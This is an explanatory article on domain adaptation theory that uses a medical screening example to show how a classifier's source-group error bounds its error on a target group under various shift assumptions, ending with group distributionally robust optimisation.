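# Transferring a classifier's error guarantee from one subpopulation to another when the loss gap between them is bounded

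## Groups, errors and the gap between them

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. For example, it might label a patient's record "refer" or "do not refer". Its developers measure how often it is wrong on one population, and a hospital or company may then use it on another. Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning theory that concerns what the measured error implies for the new population. The measured error implies nothing without some assumption about how the two populations are related, so much of the theory consists of possible assumptions and the guarantees that follow from them.

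For example, a medical screening classifier might misclassify 5% of patients in the population on which its developers trained and measured it. Another health service wants to use it on its own patients and will accept an error rate of at most 10%. The service can adopt the classifier if it has good reason to believe that the error rate will rise by no more than 5 percentage points, but finding that reason is nearly all of the difficulty.

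### Terms

The source group is the subpopulation on which developers trained and measured the classifier, and the target group is the one on which someone intends to use it. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) treats each as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y, so a group can be the patients of one hospital, the scans from one machine or the patients seen in a given year.

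Loss is the penalty for one prediction. The simplest kind, right-or-wrong loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for an incorrect one. Error (often called "risk" in the literature) is the average loss over a group, so with right-or-wrong loss it is the share of predictions that are mistakes. A low error can make a classifier look better than it is when disease is rare. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, point out that in breast cancer screening a classifier could answer "healthy" every time and still have a low error, while missing every cancer. Other losses penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm.

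The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers being considered, for example all linear rules on twenty blood measurements. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) defines a classifier's excess error on a group as its error minus the lowest error that any classifier in the class reaches on the same group. If the best rule in the class misclassifies 4% of source patients and the screening classifier misclassifies 5%, the screening classifier has a source excess error of 1 percentage point.

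The loss gap is the difference between one classifier's errors on two groups. If Δ is a limit on how far the target error can exceed the source error, then for a classifier h

error on target(h) ≤ error on source(h) + Δ.

With 5% error on the source group and Δ = 5 points, the right-hand side is 10%, so the health service can go ahead. The limit may apply to one finished classifier or to every classifier in the class. A limit for the whole class is a stronger claim, but it still holds if the developers retrain and pick a different member.

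Much of the theory bounds excess error instead. One example is the weak modulus of transfer, Hanneke and Kpotufe's term for the largest target excess error among classifiers whose source excess error is at most a given value. The health service set its requirement in terms of error, so to use such a bound it would also need to know the error of the best classifier in the class on its patients.

### What a source test set supports

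Developers normally estimate error on a held-out test set: labelled cases from the source group that they kept out of training. The statistical guarantee behind this practice is sound. In the form that Kouw and Loog give, reduced to a single classifier that the developers fixed before looking at the test cases, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of test cases. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence this comes to about 1.4 points. A measured 5% therefore supports a claim of at most about 6.4% on the source group. (The running example ignores this margin and treats 5% as the exact source error.)

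The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws strays from the mean of the distribution that produced them. A million more source cases would shrink the 1.4 points almost to nothing, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about the target error, because the inequality does not involve the target distribution.

In medicine, a model can perform much worse on new patients than on those used to develop it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on 104 models for cardiovascular disease. It uses the c-statistic, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; random guessing scores 0.5. The median fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics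 raised it only to 0.68, so the greater similarity among the outside patients explained about a third of the drop.

Another of their cases is a deep learning model for hip fracture that scored 0.78 on a random held-out portion of its own data. The score fell to 0.52 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital variables such as scanner model and order priority. The held-out score was a fair description of performance on the source group and its scanners, but a hospital with other scanners had little reason to rely on it. Testing the model at one outside hospital would not remove the problem, since Van Calster and colleagues regard a single such study as a snapshot of its own setting.

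### Four ways in which groups can differ

How much a source error is worth depends on what has changed, and four kinds of change recur in the literature.

In a mixture shift, source and target contain the same subgroups in different proportions. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) specifies that the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each subgroup stays the same. For example, a classifier might move from a clinic where 30% of patients are over 65 to one where 70% are, while patients within each age band are alike at both. A low average error at the source doesn't guarantee a low error at the target, because it can hide a high error in a subgroup that was rare at the source, as *ProME* (2026) notes.

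In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. This is covariate shift only if the same recorded readings imply the same chance of disease at either age. Even then, the classifier can do worse on older patients, because they may more often have readings on which it was already unreliable.

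Class frequencies may change between groups. In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common, but patients with it look the same as before, as do patients without it. In the ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. A classifier that called every tumour benign would therefore have an error of 26% at the oncology centres and 10% at the others, a gap of 16 points from the change in frequency alone. The real data were probably not a case of pure label shift, though, because all the models in the study had a higher c-statistic at the oncology centres. The c-statistic compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't, so a change in their numbers alone should not affect it, apart from chance.

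The label rule may change, so that the same recorded input has different label probabilities in the two groups. When the medical criteria for sepsis moved from Sepsis-2, based on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, based on organ dysfunction, the same patient record could receive a different label. The rule can also change while the definition stays the same. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which studies cancer recurrence, lists different standards of care and unrecorded genomic alterations as causes. Either can give two patients with identical records different odds of recurrence.

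These categories overlap. Suppose a finding on a scan appears in 80% of malignant tumours and 20% of benign ones at every centre. A patient with the finding has a 58% chance of cancer at a centre where 26% of tumours are malignant, but a 31% chance where 10% are. Pure label shift has changed the label probabilities for the same input. Unlike the effect of other changes in the label rule, this effect can be calculated by anyone who knows the class frequencies.

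Real groups usually differ in more than one way. Butler and colleagues consider combined shifts more common than not in healthcare, and they describe a fictional but plausible case in which investigators misdiagnose the shift. A sepsis model fails at a new hospital. The investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data as they would for covariate shift, but performance barely improves. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

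### Lipschitz conditions

Another kind of assumption limits how abruptly a function can change, without specifying which distributions stay fixed. A function satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) gives this definition in general form.

Suppose that a patient's expected loss depends only on systolic blood pressure, in the same way in both groups, and changes by at most 0.002 per millimetre of mercury (mmHg). Patients with readings of 130 and 140 then differ in expected loss by at most 0.02. If the source and target patients could be paired one to one, with nobody left over and the readings in each pair within 25 mmHg of each other, the groups' average losses would differ by at most 0.002 × 25 = 0.05, the full gap allowed in the running example.

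The constant depends on how one measures distance. For the same condition, it is 0.015 per kilopascal. No constant works for a function that jumps. A rule that flags everyone above 140 gives different answers at 139.9 and 140.1, and still does so however close the two readings are to each other on opposite sides of 140. Right-or-wrong loss jumps like this at a classifier's threshold, so theorists usually apply the condition to a smoother loss.

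### Measured, derived and assumed gaps

A limit on the loss gap can come from three places, and they differ in what they ask of the health service.

The service can measure the gap by having clinicians label a sample of target patients, computing the classifier's error on them, and subtracting the source error. Researchers who compare many subgroups at once use a similar quantity. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), for example, subtracts the worst subgroup performance from the best. A measured gap is accurate up to sampling error, without any assumptions about how the groups are related. But it requires labels from the target group, which can be slow and expensive to get, and sometimes the true outcome appears only years later.

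One can derive a bound on the gap from other assumptions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives a typical result. If the loss satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L, a model's errors on two groups differ by at most L times the transport distance between them, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The blood pressure calculation was a small instance of this. A derived bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, but it splits the problem into parts that can be examined separately. Some parts cannot be estimated, however. About two thirds of the bounds in the table compiled by Redko and colleagues contain such a term. One example is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can reach, which cannot be computed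 without target labels.

Or it can assume the gap, for example by stating that the error will rise by at most 5 points. Past results may support such an assumption. Van Calster and colleagues report that a model of COVID-19 mortality, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries, had an average c-statistic of 0.77, with a range of 0.63 to 0.87 expected in a new cohort. These results give some sense of how much performance varies, but they apply to the next hospital only if it resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other, which is also an assumption.

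If a group has no labels, its loss gap must be derived or assumed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even complete knowledge of the source group and the target inputs does not determine a classifier's target accuracy, unless further assumptions fix how labels depend on inputs in the target group. Collecting more unlabelled patients describes the inputs more precisely but does not show which of the compatible labelling mechanisms produced the data (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

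A limit on the gap is different from a tolerance for it. In *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025), the user sets a margin in advance, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy between labelled test data and unlabelled user data, and a statistical test then checks whether the drop stays within it. The 5 points in the running example are such a margin. They reflect what the health service will accept and are not evidence about its patients. Pouget and colleagues state that their test also needs assumptions about how the two populations differ, because it relies on estimates of correctness calibrated on source data alone.

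### A small gap is not a low error

A classifier that is wrong on 30% of both source and target patients has a loss gap of zero. It satisfies any limit on the gap, but the health service should still reject it. Such a limit is useful only when the source error is already low.

Equal errors also don't mean that a classifier serves both groups equally well. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the best achievable performance generally differs between subgroups because their data differ, so even a model that performs as well as possible for every subgroup will usually show gaps. Suppose the best classifier in the class has 9% error on one group and 2% on another. A classifier with 10% error on both has no loss gap, but its excess error over the best classifier is 1 percentage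 point on the first group and 8 on the second.

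## Stating how source error limits target error

If the loss gap is bounded by a constant, the target error is at most the source error plus that constant. Other assumptions give bounds that multiply the source error or take its square root. Each assumption can be written as a function F from a classifier's source error to the highest target error the assumption allows. The health service then has to check whether F(5%) is at most 10%.

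In the literature, P usually denotes the source distribution and Q the target. R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the errors of a classifier h on the two groups, and E_P(h) and E_Q(h) are its excess errors. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that the best possible error is zero on both groups, so error and excess error are equal.

### The weak modulus of transfer

In symbols, the weak modulus of Hanneke and Kpotufe is

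δ(ε) = sup { E_Q(h) : h in the class, E_P(h) ≤ ε }.

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the value approached if there is no largest. Suppose the class contains only five rules:

| Rule | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 5% |
| D | 5% | 9% |
| E | 20% | 45% |

Rules A to D have source errors of at most 5%, and D has the highest target error of the four, so δ(5%) = 9%. Similarly, δ(4%) = 5%. For any ε below 4%, only A and B qualify, so δ(ε) = 2%. If D is the screening classifier, the health service can accept it.

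No valid statement of this kind can be sharper. Someone who knows only that a rule's source error is at most 5% cannot promise a target error below 9%, since the rule might be D. So every valid F lies on or above δ. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the upper bound a tautology, but they also prove a less obvious result about training. For broad families of classification problems, each defined by a ceiling on δ, they consider the target excess error that a training method can guarantee. Up to constant factors, it cannot be lower than the smaller of two quantities: what the target data would achieve alone, and the ceiling evaluated at the accuracy that the source data achieve. Without target data, only the ceiling remains. (Their strong modulus, a refinement with two arguments, uses target data to exclude some classifiers and can be smaller.)

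### Additive bounds

One way to bound δ is to take the largest loss gap in the class:

disc(P, Q) = sup over h of |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)|.

The additive discrepancy, disc(P, Q), limits how far a classifier's error on the target Q can exceed its error on the source P: R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc(P, Q) for every classifier h in the class. If the discrepancy is 4 percentage points, a classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of at most 9%.

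The version for excess error needs one more step. Subtracting the best target error from both sides, and rewriting R_P(h) as the source excess error plus the best source error, gives

E_Q(h) ≤ E_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + (best source error − best target error).

The bracket matters when one group is harder to classify than the other. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 4% on the source and 2% on the target. A classifier with 5% source error has a source excess of 1 point, so its target excess is at most 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 points, where the 4 is the discrepancy and the 2 is the bracket. Adding the lowest target error of 2% gives 9% again. The bracket never exceeds the discrepancy, so we can use the bound δ(ε) ≤ ε + 2 disc(P, Q) without knowing the lowest errors.

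General distances between distributions also give additive bounds. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Since "the classifier is wrong" is an event, total variation is at least as large as the discrepancy. Total variation is also at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ. A divergence of 0.0032 therefore limits the gap to 4 percentage points. These distances can be much larger than the discrepancy because they include differences that don't affect any classifier in the class.

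The discrepancy can be far too large because a rule that nobody would use can determine it. Among the five rules, E is such a rule, and its gap of 25 points raises the additive bound for D from 9% to 30%.

*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example in which inputs are numbers, classifiers are cut-offs, and the correct cut-off is 1/2. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target inputs between 0 and 1. A cut-off at 0.6 is wrong on 5% of source cases and 10% of target cases, and no cut-off has a target error more than twice its source error. A cut-off at 0 is wrong on 25% of source cases and 50% of target cases, so the discrepancy is 25 points. For a classifier with 5% source error, the additive bound on target error is therefore 30%, although the true worst case is 10%.

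The remedy is to localise the discrepancy by taking the largest gap in excess error only over classifiers whose source excess error is at most some ε₀. For any ε up to ε₀, δ(ε) is at most ε plus this localised gap. With ε₀ = 5%, the localised gap is 5 points in the cut-off example and 4 points for the five rules, so the bounds at ε = 5% are 10% and 9%, both exact. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, also recommend localising because a supremum over the whole class includes bad classifiers and so overstates the target error.

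A low average source error may still be too weak a requirement. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) considers only classifiers that perform well on each label separately, so that their performance does not depend on how common each label was at the source. If two labels are equally common, an average error of 5% allows an error of 10% on one of them. If the labels are "healthy" and a rare disease, a classifier that always predicts "healthy" can achieve the same average. Requiring a low error on each label excludes such classifiers from the set over which the largest gap is taken.

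### The transfer exponent

An additive bound charges the same amount for the change of group whether the source error is 5% or 0.1%. The transfer exponent instead makes target excess error shrink with source excess error at some rate. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's later formulation, ρ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that every classifier in the class satisfies

E_Q(h) ≤ C · E_P(h)^(1/ρ) + φ,

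where φ is a floor, discussed below, and errors are fractions of 1. Set φ to zero for now. With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a source error of 5% allows a target error of 5%. With C = 1 and ρ = 2, it allows √0.05 ≈ 0.224, or 22.4%. The health service would then need a source error of 1% to meet its 10% limit, since halving the bound takes a source error four times smaller.

The case ρ = 1 arises under covariate shift if no kind of input is more than C times as common in the target as in the source, and the class contains a rule that makes the best possible prediction on every input. Differing from that rule on a given input then adds the same expected error in both groups, and such inputs are at most C times as common in the target, so target excess error is at most C times source excess error. The cut-off example has C = 2 because inputs between 0 and 1 are twice as dense in the target.

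A larger exponent arises when the source has few cases near the decision boundary. A simplified version of another example from the 2020 paper reproduces the 22.4%. Suppose that both groups contain only patients who should be referred, with scores between 0 and 1, and that the correct cut-off is 0. Target scores are spread evenly, but source patients become more common in proportion to the score, so few of them are near 0. A cut-off set too high, at t, misses a share t of the target patients but only t² of the source patients. A cut-off that misses 5% of source patients is therefore at about 0.224, so it misses about 22.4% of target patients.

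Transfer in the opposite direction is much easier. If the evenly spread group is the source, a 5% source error means a 0.25% target error. The discrepancy is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Localising it does not help either, because the additive bound adds the 4.75-point gap between the two errors to the source error and gives 9.75%, even though the gap is an improvement. Hanneke and Kpotufe call cases with ρ below 1 super-transfer, meaning that source data are more useful than the same amount of target data. This can happen when the source has more cases near the boundary, or when its labels come from a controlled laboratory and the target's labels are noisy.

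*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent ρ in terms of sample size, with n source cases about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target cases. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source patients are as useful as 10,000 target patients when ρ = 1, but only as useful as 100 when ρ = 2.

### The floor

Target excess error can stay above zero even as source excess error goes to zero. As ε shrinks to zero, δ(ε) approaches a floor, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call the "upper pivot". In a finite class, the floor is the largest target excess error among the classifiers that are best on the source. Rules A and B both make no source errors, but B is wrong on 2% of target patients, so the floor is 2%. Even unlimited source data cannot remove it, because A and B are equally accurate on the source.

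Spurious features can make target error high even when source error is zero. Suppose that at the source hospital, all patients with a lesion, and only those patients, were scanned on a machine that leaves a mark on the image. A rule that looks for the lesion and a rule that looks for the mark then give identical answers on every source patient. At the target hospital, the mark appears on a random half of the images, so the mark rule is wrong half the time. Any bound on target error that covers both rules must therefore be at least 50%, even at zero source error. The lesion rule is perfect at both hospitals, but source data can't distinguish it from the mark rule. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that a small amount of target data can be enough to reject the bad rule here.

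A change in the label rule can also create a floor. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, study language models that classify a query with the help of similar labelled examples, retrieved from a source database that may not match the target. Their bound on target excess error holds for any classifier:

target excess ≤ unreliable share + slope × source excess.

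Excess error here is measured against the best of all classifiers, not the best in a limited class. The unreliable share is an upper limit on the proportion of target cases for which the source labels are a poor guide, for example because the two groups favour opposite labels. The slope depends on how much the input densities differ and on how clear the source labels are compared with the target labels. Suppose 90% of target patients with a certain reading have the disease, against 82% of source patients. These probabilities are 0.40 and 0.32 above one half, so the ratio of source to target is 0.8. If the ratio is at least 0.8 for all but 2% of target patients, and the densities are within a factor of 1.2 of each other, the slope is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. A source excess error of 5% then bounds the target excess error at 2% + 1.5 × 5% = 9.5%, just under the limit.

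The proof is short. Where the source labels are reliable, a mistake's excess error is at most 1/0.8 times as large in the target as in the source, and the mistake occurs at most 1.2 times as often. For the other 2% of patients, each mistake's excess error is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the source can guarantee, for every pair of groups that meets the conditions, a target excess error below half the unreliable share, here 1 percentage point. The source data can look the same whichever label is correct for the patients with unreliable labels, so any method can be wrong about them.

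A few target labels may not be enough to bring target excess error below the floor. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a lower bound for problems described only by their floor and by how δ rises above it. With a 2% floor, ample source data and five labelled target patients, for every training method there is some problem in this family where the target excess error is at least 2% with probability at least one in eight. Knowing the spurious feature, or making some other assumption beyond the weak modulus, could make a lower error achievable.

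Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, quantify how the value of additional source data diminishes. In the problems they study, the source's decision boundary can be tilted relative to the target's by up to τ, and s measures how strongly the source signal points in the target's direction. Up to constants, m source cases are worth s²/(1/m + τ²) target cases. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, 400 source cases are worth 50 target cases, 10,000 are worth 96, and no number is worth more than 100, because adding source cases reduces only the 1/m term.

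Mixing some target data into the training set does not necessarily remove the floor. Chen and Feng assign each group a vote at each input, equal to the density of cases there times the difference between the two label probabilities. If the target vote is 0.2 for disease and the source vote is 0.3 against it, the mixture favours the wrong label whenever the source has more than 40% of the weight. A classifier that learns such a mixture perfectly still makes these mistakes, and the floor is the total error they add on the target. Because the votes differ between inputs, a weight that is right at one input may be wrong at another.

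### Comparing the shapes

The table below compares the bounds when the best possible error is zero on both groups.

| Bound on target error | 5% source error | 1% source error | 0% source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error + 4 points | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| C = 1, ρ = 1, no floor | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| C = 2, ρ = 1, no floor | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| C = 1, ρ = 2, no floor | 22.4% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 × source error + 2 points | 9.5% | 3.5% | 2% |

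At 5% source error, the square-root bound is much worse than the additive one, and it becomes better only below about 0.17%. The health service has a finished classifier with 5% error, so it needs only the value of each bound at that error. A developer who expects to keep improving the classifier on source data should care about the exponent and the floor.

Most published bounds are additive. In the table compiled by Redko and colleagues, 18 of 24 entries add a measure of the difference between groups to the source error, and three multiply the source error by such a measure. Additive bounds are convenient, but they can never fall below the measured difference, even if the true minimum is zero. Only one of the three multiplicative bounds contains only terms that can be estimated. It uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures built from density ratios.

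A steeper slope also allows a smaller constant. A straight line that lies on or above all five rules needs a constant of 25 points with slope 1, 5 points with slope 2, and 2 points with slope 2.15. At 5% source error, the three lines give bounds of 30%, 15% and 12.75%, so the steepest is best here. All three are above the true 9% because each line must also lie on or above rule E. Chen and Feng calculate the smallest constant for every slope in their setting and use the combination that gives the lowest bound. They need the whole family of combinations because source and target votes can nearly cancel at some inputs. Mistakes there add almost nothing to the error on the mixture but a lot to the error on the target, so no finite slope is enough without a constant.

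### Every classifier or one classifier

A limit for the whole class still holds after retraining, but it gives a larger bound. The health service would have to justify a limit that covers rule E, and the resulting bound would be 30%.

An assumption about one classifier requires only that R_Q(h) − R_P(h) ≤ 5 points for the classifier in use. Rule D satisfies it with a gap of 4 points, regardless of how E behaves. But the assumption no longer applies if developers retrain the classifier or even change its referral threshold, since either change produces a different classifier. It is also harder to support with general facts about the two populations, because the evidence has to concern this classifier's mistakes on these patients, which usually requires labelled target cases.

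The localised form is a compromise that covers any classifier whose source excess error stays below ε₀, so the service can accept an updated version after testing it on source data alone. The service does not need to know the best source error, because excess error is never larger than error, so a source error of at most 5% guarantees an excess error of at most 5%. But the service must defend a claim about all classifiers that do reasonably well on the source, including ones that rely on spurious features. Zhang and colleagues also define a localised discrepancy for a single given classifier.

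This choice matters most when the health service selects a classifier from many candidates. Suppose it assumes a gap of at most 5 points for "the classifier we will use" and then picks the candidate with the lowest source error. If it had no target evidence about that candidate beforehand, it was in effect assuming the 5-point limit for every candidate it might have picked.

### Why δ is usually unknown

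Calculating δ(5%) requires target labels, because it depends on the target excess error of every classifier whose source excess error is at most 5%. A health service with enough labels for that could instead measure the screening classifier's error on its own patients. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe even the strong modulus, which uses target data, as unknown in advance and impractical to estimate. The additive discrepancy, the constants C and ρ, and the floor are also defined through target errors, so choosing a form for the bound does not determine their values.

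A partial way around this is to measure disagreements between classifiers instead of errors, since disagreements can be measured without labels. The marginal transfer exponent in Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2020 paper, γ, compares how often a classifier disagrees with the best source classifier on each group's inputs. If that best source classifier is also best on the target, a classifier's target excess error is at most the share of target patients on whom the two disagree. γ limits that share in terms of the same share among source patients. A condition on label noise then limits the source share to a constant times the source excess error to the power β, where β is 1 in the easiest case and smaller when labels near the boundary are noisier. Together these steps give ρ ≤ γ/β. With γ = 1, β = 1/2 and constants of 1, a source excess of 5% allows a target excess of 22.4%, even though neither group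 is short of cases near the boundary. Unlabelled target data can help estimate γ, but the shared best classifier remains an assumption.

Other bounds similarly replace δ with the proportions of known subgroups, the transport distance between inputs, or the disagreement between pairs of classifiers, and add an assumption that connects the measurable quantity to target error. Each F lies on or above δ when its assumption holds. The health service can accept the classifier if F(5%) is at most 10%, but the classifier may still be safe if F(5%) is 30%, as in the cut-off example, where the true worst case was 10%.

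## When only the proportions of known groups change

Suppose the health service treats the same kinds of patients as the source, but in different proportions. It can then calculate the classifier's error on its own patients from the error on each group at the source and the share of its patients in each group. It doesn't need to know which of its patients have the disease.

Number the groups k = 1, 2 and so on. Group k makes up a share π_k of source patients and π′_k of target patients, and the classifier has error R_k on it in both places. The source error is the weighted average Σ π_k R_k and the target error is Σ π′_k R_k, so the loss gap is

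target error − source error = Σ (π′_k − π_k) R_k.

Suppose 90% of source patients belong to group A, where the classifier has 3% error, and 10% to group B, where it has 23%. The source error is 2.7% + 2.3% = 5%. If the two groups are equally common at the target, the error there is 13%, and if every target patient belongs to group B, it is 23%. The error stays within the service's limit of 10% if group B makes up at most 35% of its patients, because 3% + 0.35 × 20% = 10%.

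The service may know only roughly how far the shares have moved. The total variation distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the absolute differences |π′_k − π_k|. It equals the share of patients who would have to switch groups to turn one mixture into the other. Each switch raises the expected error by at most the range of the group errors, so

loss gap ≤ total variation × (highest group error − lowest group error).

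Going from 90/10 to 50/50 moves 40% of patients, and the groups' error rates differ by up to 20 points, so the bound is 8 points. This equals the actual increase, from 5% to 13%. With two groups, the bound is always exact when the worse group grows. It can be loose with more groups. For example, if 10% of patients move from A to a third group with 5% error, the overall error rises by 0.2 points, but the bound is 2 points.

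This calculation needs a weaker assumption than the usual definition of a mixture shift, which keeps the whole distribution within each group unchanged. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume only that each classifier's expected loss within each group is the same at the source and the target. For a single finished classifier, only that classifier's error within each group has to stay the same.

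Each group's error is harder to measure than the average error. A test set of 10,000 source patients contains only about 1,000 from group B, so the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 4.3 points for B, compared with 1.4 points for the whole set. If B's true error is 27.3%, B can make up at most 29% of patients before the average error exceeds the 10% limit.

A service that doesn't know its proportions at all can use the worst-group error. An average of group errors never exceeds the largest one, so the error is at most 23% for every mixture of A and B.

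### Groups that nobody has labelled

Source data often don't record the groups that matter. The service might be willing to assume only that its patients resemble some subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. The source error is α times the error on that subpopulation plus a contribution from everyone else, which can't be negative. Therefore

error on the subpopulation ≤ source error / α.

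With 5% source error and α = 10%, the bound is 50%, which is the true error if all the mistakes fall within that tenth of patients. The service could accept the classifier only if α were at least 50%.

A tighter bound requires some knowledge of where the mistakes are. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers only subpopulations that depend on a set of attributes Z chosen by the evaluator, such as age and sex. Let μ(Z) be the average loss of source patients with attributes Z. The worst subpopulation of size α is the share α of patients with the highest μ(Z). The worst-case error is the average of μ(Z) over these patients, a quantity known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

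In the example, let Z be membership of A or B. The worst tenth of patients is group B, with 23% error. The worst fifth is B plus an equal number of patients from A, with 13% error, and the worst half has 7%. Li and colleagues also define a certificate, α*, as the smallest subpopulation size for which the worst-case error is acceptable. If the limit is 10% error, α* is about 29%, because B makes up 35% of the worst subpopulation of that size. A small α* is good because even small subpopulations then have acceptable errors.

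The bound applies even if the target is not part of the source, provided that no value of Z is more than 1/α times as common in the target as in the source and the average loss for each value of Z is unchanged. A subpopulation of size α can match the proportions in such a target by including only some of the source patients with given attributes.

If Z contains only age, the bound does not cover groups that differ in something else. But if Z contains the full record and the label, a subpopulation can consist mostly of misclassified patients, and for right-or-wrong loss the bound is again the source error divided by α.

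Estimating μ(Z) is difficult because each patient provides a single loss, and few patients share the same detailed attributes. Li and colleagues fit a model that predicts the loss from Z on one part of the data, then average its predictions over the share α of patients with the highest predicted loss in the other part. They then add the mean difference between actual and predicted loss among those patients. If the model predicts 20% error for the worst tenth, but the held-out patients in that tenth have 23%, the corrected estimate is 23%. This estimate can still be too low if that tenth is not the true worst tenth, which has at least as high an error as any other. Small subpopulations need more data, because the bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/α.

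Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z was the entire patient record. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was as much as six times the average. This is a serious deterioration, but well below the bound of twenty times the average that comes from dividing the average loss by α = 0.05. A simple linear model did about as well on the worst 5% as three more complex ones.

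Their other experiment tested whether the worst-case estimate helps in choosing a model. Four models classified land use in satellite images from 2003 to 2013 with accuracies of 59% to 61%. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on the pretrained image model CLIP, had the lowest estimated worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, against 51–53% and 31–33% for the others. Choosing by the worst-case estimate would therefore have selected the best model without any later images. This supports using the estimate to rank models, but it is weaker evidence for the bound itself, because changes over five years need not be a mixture shift.

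### Smooth losses and unmeasured variables

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, train models to perform well on every subpopulation of at least a given size, where membership may depend on a patient's inputs but not on the label. This restriction matters when outcomes are partly chance. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of the patients with any given record, no group chosen by records alone has more than 5% error. If the choice can also depend on labels, a group containing a tenth of the patients can have 50% error, because it can include every misclassified patient.

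With finite data, however, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Most detailed records occur only once, so a sufficiently flexible rule based on records alone can also single out the misclassified patients. Duchi and colleagues avoid this with a Lipschitz condition on the expected loss given the record. To find a bad subpopulation, they assign each patient a weight h(x) and look for the weights that maximise the average of

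h(x) × (loss − η),

where η is a threshold. The Lipschitz condition allows them to consider only weights that change gradually from one record to the next, and the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. One misclassified patient among many similar patients whom the classifier got right has little effect on it. A whole neighbourhood of misclassified patients has a large effect.

The guarantee needs a lot of data when there are many input variables. It contains an error term that shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where n is the number of patients, d is the number of input variables, and p is a setting that speeds up convergence but loosens the bound as it increases. With p = 2 and 20 variables, 10,000 times as many patients reduce this term by only about a third. The method performed well in experiments even with many variables, and Duchi and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee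 is too pessimistic.

So far, we have assumed that a given record has the same label probabilities in every subpopulation. Duchi and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic for a model that predicts reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location may affect reoffending and differ between racial groups, so people with the same record can have different chances of reoffending. Duchi and colleagues therefore extend the method to allow for unmeasured variables. The more these variables can affect the expected loss for a given record, the looser the upper bound becomes.

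In the simplest case, if unmeasured variables can raise the error for any record by at most 4 points, they can raise the error of any subpopulation by at most 4 points. The source data can't establish that limit because they don't contain the variables, so the health service would have to justify it from medical knowledge or other studies.

### Training for the worst group

Another way to reduce the bound is to train a classifier whose group errors are closer together. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest group loss instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for large neural networks. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats the following steps:

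1. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by the exponential of a step size times that loss, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

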